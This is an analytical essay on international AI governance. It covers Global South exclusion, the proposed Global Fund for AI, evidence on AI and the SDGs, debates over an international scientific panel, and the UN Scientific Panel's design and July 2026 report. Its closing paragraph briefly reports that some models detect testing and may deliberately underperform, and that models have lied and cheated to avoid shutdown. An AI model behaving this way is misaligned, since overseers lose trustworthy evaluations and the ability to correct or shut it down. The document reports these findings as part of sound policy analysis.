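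These figures do not quite describe a divide between rich and poor countries, since Germany and Japan are in the last 10 per cent along with Chad. China speaks for the excluded countries but is one of the two that are not excluded. The gap in use is much smaller than the gap in production. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports from the Panel's November brief that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South.

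The other standard figure is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are absent from the major discussions of AI governance. It comes from the Advisory Body's count of seven initiatives outside the UN, so it is narrower than the usual wording implies. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, took the figure from that count, and the UN Panel repeats it, so three UN documents rely on one finding. The same countries could vote on both General Assembly resolutions and attend the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. They were missing from the forums that rich countries had set up, which is a fair grievance, since the OECD and the G7 wrote much of the language that later texts borrowed.

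### What the excluded countries want

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out the needs in most detail in his July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries at tier 0, "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and connections, few structured data sets and hardly any specialists. Those at tier 4, "AI developers", train their own large models. The proposals focus on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or government bodies have basic computing facilities and AI pilots are under way in clinics, schools or farming.

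This takes modest computing power. A tier 0 country would start with a small local facility and rent the rest from cloud providers, which is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a leading one. The UN Panel reached a similar view in its November 2026 brief. As Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes it, countries can adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using rented computers and carefully chosen local data. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But as the Panel's July report explains, anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse.

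Local data may be the better investment. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the July report cites an estimate that over 1,000 have the social and digital foundations to be included in AI systems, though developers cater to only a small fraction. The gap also affects safety, because models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A filter tuned to American fraud may also miss a mobile-money scam in an East African language. The November brief found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of anything a country can pay for but currently attract the least investment.

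Countries also need skills. Guterres's report calls for people who can build models, people who can adapt them and people who can use them at work, along with incentives for graduates to stay in the country. Governments need their own expertise too. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

That lack of expertise affects the last demand, a role in making the rules. Barbados's prime minister told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A delegation cannot use that opportunity in practice if none of its members can read a technical standard, which is why Guterres's report treats basic technical capacity as a condition of taking part in negotiations.

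### The Global Fund on AI

The Advisory Body had proposed a global fund to pay for this, but the Compact included only a request for voluntary funding options. Guterres's report responded with a design for a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mainly on grants to countries at tiers 0 and 1. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would guide its decisions, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. The Fund could release money as countries met agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

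Contributions would be voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money, and the report suggests that large technology platforms might donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion this way, the platforms would need to process $30 trillion of these transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The report compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments required passengers to pay that charge.

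Guterres renewed the call in New Delhi in February 2026 with a target of $3 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN's published text of the speech. The Fund was still a proposal when the Congolese prime minister endorsed it in September. Other funding has progressed faster. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing a joint AI initiative in five countries in October. A summit on AI in Africa had earlier resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres's report warned that several such announcements did not identify a source of money, and that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

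### How much could AI help the SDGs?

The argument for spending this money depends on AI being useful for development. For years, its supporters have relied on *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), which counts 134 targets helped by AI and 59 hindered by it.

The ten authors acted as their own panel of experts. They divided the 17 goals among themselves and searched the literature for evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. They needed only one published study to record a link. A colleague who had not worked on the goal then reviewed the links, and the group discussed them until it agreed. For example, the group found that AI could both help and hinder the first target under the poverty goal. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, which may attract aid, but it may also raise the qualifications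 that jobs require, leaving poorer people further behind.

Vinuesa and colleagues also produced a weighted version, so that a speculative essay would count for less than a careful measurement. They graded each reference from A, for strong and generalisable evidence, to D, for pure theory, and weighted the grades 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For each target they used only the best reference for benefit and the best for harm. The share of targets that AI might help fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share it might hinder fell from 35 to 23 per cent. The evidence of harm was therefore weaker than the evidence of benefit, but that does not make the harms less likely. Vinuesa and colleagues suspected that researchers and companies prefer to publish positive results, and that harms take longer to show up.

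The study has worse problems as a forecast. Many of its sources described prototypes or laboratory tests, and a slightly better way to spot oil spills adds as much to the total as a cure for hunger would. The authors found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research, which are the countries the development argument is about, and none of their institutions was in a developing country. The study also came out in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. It was a reasonable first survey of the literature, and its authors were open about most of these limits. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a general web page, is less careful and credits AI with the potential to advance "around 80%" of the SDGs. The figure probably comes from the 79 per cent of targets for which somebody had published at least one encouraging study.

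Later work has not produced a much better estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 131 studies of AI that individuals choose to use, such as voice assistants and health apps. They found 342 uses and scored the effect of each on the SDGs from −3 to +3. The average was 1.02, which they describe as slightly positive. The average for peace, justice and strong institutions was −0.21, mostly because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots. But the studies gave no information about effects for 221 of the 342 uses, and one researcher assigned the scores based on how each article described the effect. No use was directly linked to the goals on poverty, gender equality or clean water. The review also left out systems that governments and companies deploy, so a finance minister could not use it to decide whether to buy one.

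Economic forecasts vary widely too. According to the Reuters story, the World Bank has said AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, while the IMF expects it to boost sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over ten years, under the right conditions. These estimates are so far apart that planning around either would be unwise. The UN Panel's November brief describes the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models as uncertain. The panel is more confident about tools for particular tasks, which have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network.

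### Eye screening in India

One of those tools screens for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. People often notice nothing until they have lost some sight, and treatment works much better before then. A health worker photographs the retina, a model checks the photo for damage, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India, and the UN Panel credits the programme with saving thousands of them from preventable blindness. It attributes this to both the model and an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. The Panel does not estimate how many of these patients the network would have found without AI, so the model's own contribution is unknown. But the model clearly depends on the network, because a correct diagnosis does not help a patient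 who has no clinic to go to. More generally, the Panel finds that AI has brought measurable health benefits where referrals, clinical staff and follow-up care were in place and translation into local languages was reliable.

This supports the demand for broad investment rather than a narrow focus on computers. A country with data centres but no eye clinics would get little from the model. Some of the money for AI might do more good if it were spent on nurses.

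### Where rights and development meet, and where they part

The eye programme would also please most human rights lawyers. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises the right to health and, in Article 15, everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In 1986 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development, which entitles all people to take part in and benefit from development. Advocates of development can therefore also present exclusion from AI as a human rights complaint.

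Their legal position is weaker than this suggests. The 1986 declaration is soft law, and the United States voted against it. The United States, which has three quarters of the computing power, is also not a party to the Covenant and so has no obligations under Article 15. States that have ratified the Covenant promise to realise its rights partly through international assistance, but governments dispute whether this obliges any particular rich country to pay. Human rights law mainly gives people claims against their own government, but the development-first demand is largely addressed to foreign governments and companies, which helps to explain why the Global Fund has to ask for donations.

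The two approaches conflict when a government wants to use AI to strengthen the state or speed up growth in ways that would restrict people's liberties. A poor country that linked its tax, land and mobile-phone records to find households that qualify for cash payments could reduce hunger quickly, but it would also give the interior ministry a detailed file on every citizen. Similarly, a model trained on speech in a minority language could let farmers ask about crop disease but also help the police monitor their calls. A development ministry would look at the number of households reached, while a court applying the proportionality test would ask whether a less intrusive method would work and who else could open the files.

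Guterres's report addresses rights, but its tiers show how easily they can come later. Countries at tier 1 are already testing AI in health and education, and those at tier 2 are adopting it more systematically. Legal frameworks on discrimination, privacy and access to remedies appear as a step toward tier 3. The tiers partly describe how countries tend to develop, and the report calls for officials to learn about human rights from the start. Still, a country that followed the sequence could run a system like SyRI for years before anyone it flagged had a way to complain.

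Defenders of putting development first sometimes reply that poor countries cannot yet afford European safeguards. The 1986 declaration does little to support this argument, because it treats failure to observe civil and political rights as an obstacle to development that states should remove. Vinuesa and colleagues likewise say the SDGs should complement human rights, not replace them.

### Goals without duty-bearers

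Rights are easier to enforce than goals because a right identifies someone who has a duty to fulfil it. If a government database wrongly cuts off a widow's pension, she has a claim, the government has a duty, and in some countries a judge can order it to pay. The SDGs have no equivalent. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the UN regards the targets as aspirational and that each government sets its own national targets. One target was to strive for universal and affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020. In 2026 about two billion people, 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline, by Boechat's account, and no government or company was held accountable.

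The development-first side replies that rights are empty without the resources to enforce them. The SyRI claimants won because the Netherlands has well-funded courts, privacy groups with lawyers and a large trade union. In a country where nobody can audit an AI model, it is very hard to enforce the right not to be discriminated against by one. The UN Panel found that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. The development-first side is right on this point, and rights advocates should support the Fund.

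But money alone does not produce safeguards. Boechat reports that 83 per cent of the OECD's mostly rich members have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment. The Global Fund's milestones could partly fill this gap if they made grants for welfare or health systems conditional on an impact assessment and a working complaints procedure. Some recipients would probably call that another form of gatekeeping, and they would have a point if donors did not accept the same conditions at home.

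## The case for a standing international scientific panel

A government that cannot audit an AI model has to rely on somebody else's account of what the model can do, and the most detailed account usually comes from the company selling it. Supporters of an international scientific panel want governments to have an account from independent scientists as well. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments have to make decisions about AI before strong evidence of its effects exists.
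2. Developers know more about their systems than the officials who must regulate them.
3. Most states cannot evaluate the most capable models themselves.
4. A standing body keeps expertise and comparable methods that one-off reports lose.
5. Negotiators who accept the same facts can confine their disputes to values and interests.

The claims about evidence, information and national capacity are well supported, though a panel would only partly solve each problem. The claim about negotiators matters most for international governance but has the weakest evidence.

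### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes researchers time to collect and assess. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

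Rules based on computing power show the drawbacks of both regulating early and waiting. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. This was a reasonable measure, because models trained with more computing power had tended to be more capable. Developers then made large gains by letting models compute for longer when answering a question, which does not count towards the training total. A threshold based on training may therefore miss some models that pose systemic risk. But if lawmakers had waited for the science to settle, they would have had no threshold in the meantime.

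Major legislation typically takes years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. The UN Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

A panel can shorten the delay between research and policy by telling governments what scientists already know and which gaps most need study. It cannot supply evidence about harms that have not happened yet, and its reports go out of date. A panel could also make it easier to delay regulation, since a minister who did not want to regulate could propose waiting for the next report.

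### What developers know

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot easily check this information by repeating the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UN Panel adds that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

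The gap is widest for models that companies use internally but don't release. Regulators can learn about a public model from users, researchers and competitors, whatever the developer discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A company could break the rules with such a model for years, and nobody outside the company would know unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

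This is a strong argument for disclosure, but a panel that reviews published research would not see unpublished test results either. Legislation is a more direct remedy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel through which employees can raise concerns. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure benefits developers too, because it earns more trust than silence, though it accepts that they may have legitimate concerns about disclosing. However, confidential summaries for American officials do not help regulators in other countries, such as Kenya.

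A panel would be more useful if it had a reliable supply of company data. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as national AI safety institutes, could collect the data, remove or combine sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. Companies that took part voluntarily might still be selective about what they shared. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively. Unless companies were legally required to share data, a panel would probably know little about unreleased models beyond what is in published research.

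### Countries that cannot test

The UN Panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. By August 2024, only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced AI. But Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may only be able to run the tests that need the deepest access and highest security clearance on models developed in their own country. For those tests, most institutes would have to rely on someone else's results for the leading American and Chinese models.

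Having one panel review the research for everyone makes sense for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether a model can find flaws in widely used software. If 193 governments each reviewed the same research, they would duplicate each other's work, and most of them could not do it well. But a global panel cannot tell Senegal's education ministry whether a tutoring app helps children who speak Wolof at home, because there is little research on such questions. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking settings. Countries would still need people who could run local tests, so a panel would not replace the spending on national capacity that developing countries have asked for.

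### Proposals from 2018 to 2024

Canada and France made the first serious attempt to create a panel. In June 2018 they called for an international study group on AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). That December they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was very broad, covering technology, the economy, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

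Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes how the planned International Panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States was the only G7 country that did not support the plan at first. It joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The plan changed because the Trump administration did not want any association with the climate panel. The 15 founding members listed in Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* did not include China or any African country.

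GPAI's members disagreed about what it was for. Many of its experts expected to recommend policies, but several governments insisted that policy was their job and wanted practical tools. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, which left other members with little sense of ownership. GPAI still almost doubled its membership, to 29, before it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

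The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived interest in a panel. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They noted that a commission would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas the latest climate assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the commission could encourage more research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also worried that broad political representation would make consensus harder, and thought that less formal panels might respond faster.

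In an October 2023 newspaper article, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for a panel on AI safety. Eight days later, they and five others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published design principles for the panel. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, wanted companies to feel comfortable sharing detailed information with the panel, which would protect their intellectual property and have no regulatory powers.

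The newspaper article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) argued that lawmakers had to understand AI "before we charge head first into over-regulating". That order suited Suleyman and Amodei, whose companies faced regulation. Their argument may still be right, but their stake in regulation is a good reason to keep a panel's funding and membership out of the industry's control. The design principles call for stable funding and complete analytic independence.

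The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England that November commissioned a single report on advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Even this drew opposition from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, whose *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* objected to any panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

By August 2024 a UN panel looked likely, and Pouget, Dennis and their co-authors proposed two separate reports because they thought no single process could be quick, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to every government. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved in writing it. Independent academics would produce a narrower report at least once a year, hosted by a body such as the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes or the International Science Council.

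| Proposal | Scope | Members | Link to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and France, 2018 | AI and its effects on society, grounded in human rights | Scientists, companies, civil society and governments | Reports at members' request, to guide policy |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Wide geographic representation at the top, mostly scientists in working groups | Intergovernmental, with a buffer between experts and policymakers |
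| Suleyman and colleagues, 2023 | Safety and security only | Experts from around the world, including from companies | Informs governments but makes no policy |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024: UN report | A wide range of risks and benefits | Scientists and government representatives | Governments help to write the report |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024: independent report | Risks of advanced AI only | Independent academics from different countries | Governments might endorse the questions but do not control the answers |

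The UN Panel combines the broad scope of the proposed UN report with scientists' control over the text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they feared it could dilute the material on risk and miss the political support that governments' involvement brings.

### Risks alone, or benefits as well?

Suleyman and colleagues wanted to restrict the panel to safety and security because they considered these the most urgent problems. A narrow panel can also work faster and in more technical depth, and its members have fewer subjects to disagree about. Bengio and colleagues give another reason to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities: the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest.

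The argument for including benefits is partly political. Many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Pouget and colleagues place China, France and many low-income countries in this group. Covering only risks appears to settle in advance which concern matters more, and governments that disagree may ignore the findings. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the Bletchley report raised this objection to the interim version in 2024, recording a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The United States and Britain, however, might worry that a broader report would draw attention away from risks.

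There is also a practical argument for covering both benefits and risks. A government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models needs to know how much they help local developers as well as criminals. Companies have an incentive to publicise the benefits, which is a good reason to have someone independent check their claims. The published estimates of AI's contribution to the SDGs are weak enough to need the same scrutiny as claims about catastrophe.

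On balance, governments need evidence on both, but they do not need it in the same document or on the same schedule. The two existing assessments have moved towards this separation. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work.

### Does the panel have to be permanent?

An occasional report can also drop topics from one edition to the next. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the second did not. A government that wanted to know whether AI bias had become better or worse would have to turn to other experts, who might measure it differently. A standing body with a fixed set of questions could track the same problem for years.

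A standing panel could also maintain the tests used to measure AI capabilities. Leading models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, which then cannot distinguish a capable model from a better one. The panel would need a stable staff to introduce harder tests and run the old and new ones on the same models for a while, so that scores from different years remain comparable.

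A permanent mandate does not guarantee a stable staff. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a standing organisation, but its uncertain funding led to frequent turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The *International AI Safety Report* began with a one-year mandate but has reached a second edition, with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

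Some of the continuity so far has come from one person, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired a GPAI working group, helped write the proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel. This continuity is useful but fragile. A panel needs secure funding and consistent questions more than permanent legal status, although that status may help it get both.

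### Would shared facts change anything?

Pouget and colleagues argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they accept that it does not guarantee cooperation. Governments made some progress in all of their examples. To show that the science made a difference, they would also need cases in which governments had the science and failed to cooperate, or cooperated without it.

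Scientists also have to agree before governments can share their conclusions. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes summarising evidence from forming a consensus about it. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he found no established process for building consensus and wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to lead one. Where experts remain divided, as they do over whether AI could cause human extinction, a panel can describe the disagreement accurately, but each government can still choose the experts it prefers.

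Sceptics' more basic objection is that governments often disagree because they want different things. A panel can still help when they disagree about the size of a risk. Suppose a testing rule would cost two countries $2 billion a year each and prevent a disaster that would cost each $1 trillion. Country A puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 1 per cent, so it values the rule at $10 billion a year and supports it. Country B puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, so it values the rule at $100 million a year and opposes it. If a panel persuades both that the chance is 0.5 per cent, each will value the rule at $5 billion a year, and they can agree.

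Suppose that B's companies would also earn an extra $20 billion a year without the rule. The rule would then cost B $22 billion, so B would still oppose it after accepting the panel's estimate. B would support it only if the chance of disaster were above 2.2 per cent. Shared facts might also make matters worse. If a panel established that advanced AI gives its owner a large military advantage, rival governments could accept the finding and race harder to build it.

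American policy gives the sceptics some support. Bommasani contrasts the speeches of two US vice presidents at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in February 2025, weeks after the first *International AI Safety Report* came out, J.D. Vance began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The administration had changed, but the evidence of risk remained. This shift counts against the power of shared facts, but it also fits poorly with the theory of fixed national interests, because America's economic and strategic position had changed much less than its government.

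A panel is therefore most likely to help when governments want the same outcome but disagree about what threatens it. For example, almost no government wants amateurs to make biological weapons. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of a randomised trial to test whether AI would enable non-experts to do so. A clear result might persuade governments unmoved by a general warning. Findings about AI's military value or which countries profit from it are less likely to lead governments to agree.

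Researchers could test the two explanations by recording governments' positions on several specific proposals before the panel reports on some of them. If shared facts matter, positions should move closer together on the proposals the panel's findings address, and much less on similar proposals they don't. Governments whose earlier estimates were furthest from the findings should shift the most. If interests dominate, governments will accept the findings but keep their positions, and the size of their AI industries or their dependence on foreign models would predict those positions. Governments may also reject findings that would cost them money, which would prevent the panel from establishing shared facts.

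The comparison would be imperfect because a panel may choose subjects on which governments already nearly agree. An experiment could avoid this problem. Before a negotiation, organisers could brief a randomly chosen half of the delegations on a new finding, record every delegation's position, and then brief the rest.

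## How the UN scientific panel works and what it has found

The General Assembly created its own panel on 26 August 2025, well before anyone could test whether shared facts bring governments closer together. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's rules in about a page. Most of the rules protect the UN Panel's work from governments, companies or scientists with a policy to promote, though nearly all of these protections have drawbacks.

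### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Governments may nominate candidates, but members do not represent their countries, so a foreign ministry has no authority to make a member delete a sentence. Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the Panel's July 2026 report. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings, and a minister who dislikes one can dismiss it as the members' personal opinion.

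Fixed terms let the Assembly bring in new expertise, which matters in a fast-changing field. But the resolution does not stagger the terms, which is odd for a body whose supporters value its continuity. All 40 members started together, so every seat will fall vacant in early 2029 unless the Assembly arranges something else.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Without this limit, American and Chinese researchers could easily have filled half the seats. The members listed in the July report come from 37 countries, and 156 UN member states have no members. Only China, Germany and the United States have two, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. The nationality limit does not cover residence, so it does not restrict how many members work at American universities. The affiliation limit prevents any one company from supplying more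 than two members, but ten companies could still supply twenty between them. UN employees cannot be members.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must continue to do so if the Assembly appoints them. This lets the Secretary-General reject someone with a serious conflict. However, the resolution does not require the disclosures to be published or set out a procedure for members whose interests change, such as standing aside from a chapter. The weakness of relying on disclosure soon became apparent when Ahmed (2026) reported links between the Panel and funders of the companies it assesses, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

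The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so that neither group can treat the Panel as the other's project. This narrows the choice for each post, but that seems a minor drawback.

The Panel must produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year, meaning the report may inform decisions but may not recommend which policy to adopt. For example, the Panel can report that users can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, but it cannot tell governments to ban such models. Governments that disagree about a ban can then accept the same report, but they get less help choosing a policy. The Panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research, so it cannot run its own tests to settle a disputed question.

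A yearly report would often be out of date, so the resolution allows the Panel to add thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed. This may turn out to be its most useful power, because the members do not need permission to use it.

Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no right to approve the Panel's text. Without that step, the Panel is faster and can be blunter, but governments have less reason to feel bound by the result. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, calls the balance between scientific freedom and political acceptance "a fragile equilibrium".

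The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. This probably made the Panel easier for military powers to accept, but it leaves out some of the most serious uses of the technology. The July report does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The boundary between civilian and military AI is awkward in practice, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software could also find them in an enemy's power grid.

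The Assembly did not give the Panel its own budget. UN staff support it "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. This avoided a fight over the UN budget, but the Panel has to ask for money. At the co-chairs' first briefing to the Assembly, one of them appealed for funds to hold more meetings in person.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's first full annual report is due a few months earlier, in May. An early review lets governments fix mistakes in the Panel's design, but it also lets them punish the Panel if it has embarrassed them.

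### From open call to report

The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men include computer scientists, economists, lawyers, doctors and philosophers. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

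The members then had less than four months to write a report. Bengio explained how they did it on 19 June, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). They split into seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
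- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met online every week. After the Panel met in Madrid for three days in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team to handle urgent decisions. By the end, the Panel had held over 60 online meetings, and most members were attending two or three a week.

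UN staff helped with the writing, but the findings did not need UN approval. Three people from the United Nations University edited and drafted, answering to the Panel on matters of substance, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as the human rights office. Their involvement is slightly awkward because UN employees cannot be Panel members, but 40 people with other jobs could hardly have finished in time without help.

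The Panel released the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. It called the report preliminary and said that its members broadly agreed, but that none of them had to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement across national lines had been remarkably easy on most issues. But she said governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because consensus pulls a text towards the centre.

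That warning about how committees work is fair, but outsiders cannot check it because the report does not record how many members wanted stronger or weaker wording on any point. This omission is unfortunate, since the Panel regards documenting scientific disagreement as part of its job.

### How far to trust the report

The report has 386 references for under 40 pages of findings. They include randomised trials and articles in leading journals, but also unpublished papers, news stories and AI companies' announcements. The Panel does not grade the strength of each finding, so a reader has to look up the reference to learn whether a number came from a careful experiment or a company's blog. The Panel had also not yet set up a formal way to consult outside experts, which Bengio mentioned as a possible next step.

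The Panel relies on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs, for some important claims, including those about the evidence dilemma and developers' control over safety testing. These claims may well be right, but governments should not count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also shows signs of haste. Its executive summary credits AI-run chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but in the main text the gain is in data throughput. A laboratory can collect ten times as much data without discovering new materials ten times as fast. Many officials will read only the summary, which is available in all six official UN languages, whereas the report's web page offers the full text only in English and French.

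### Capabilities in spring 2026

The Panel's main message is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Its evidence for this growth comes largely from standard tests. The Panel's figures run to about April or May 2026.

| Test | What it involves | Earlier best score | Best score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% (16 months earlier) | 45% |
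| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% (2023) | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% (January 2025) | 88% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws in real software | 22.6% (a year earlier) | 83.1% |

Test scores poorly predict what a model can do in an office, so the Panel also uses a measure from the independent evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every 6.6 months until October 2024, and every 4.6 months after that. The Panel expected that, if this continued, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) would take on work that occupies programmers for days or weeks.

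The July report's figures were soon out of date. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Anyone who uses the July report as a description of current AI will underestimate what current models can do, and the next annual report will have the same problem soon after it comes out.

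Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with help from advanced AI models, they fixed 423. The ability to find such bugs also helps attackers, so the companies that developed the strongest of these models limited access to them. The Panel treats the fact that private companies made this decision as a sign of gaps in international governance.

### Why testing is getting harder

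The Panel's work is strongest on the weaknesses of AI testing. A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, so its score may be little evidence of how it would handle new questions. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. In laboratory experiments, models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.

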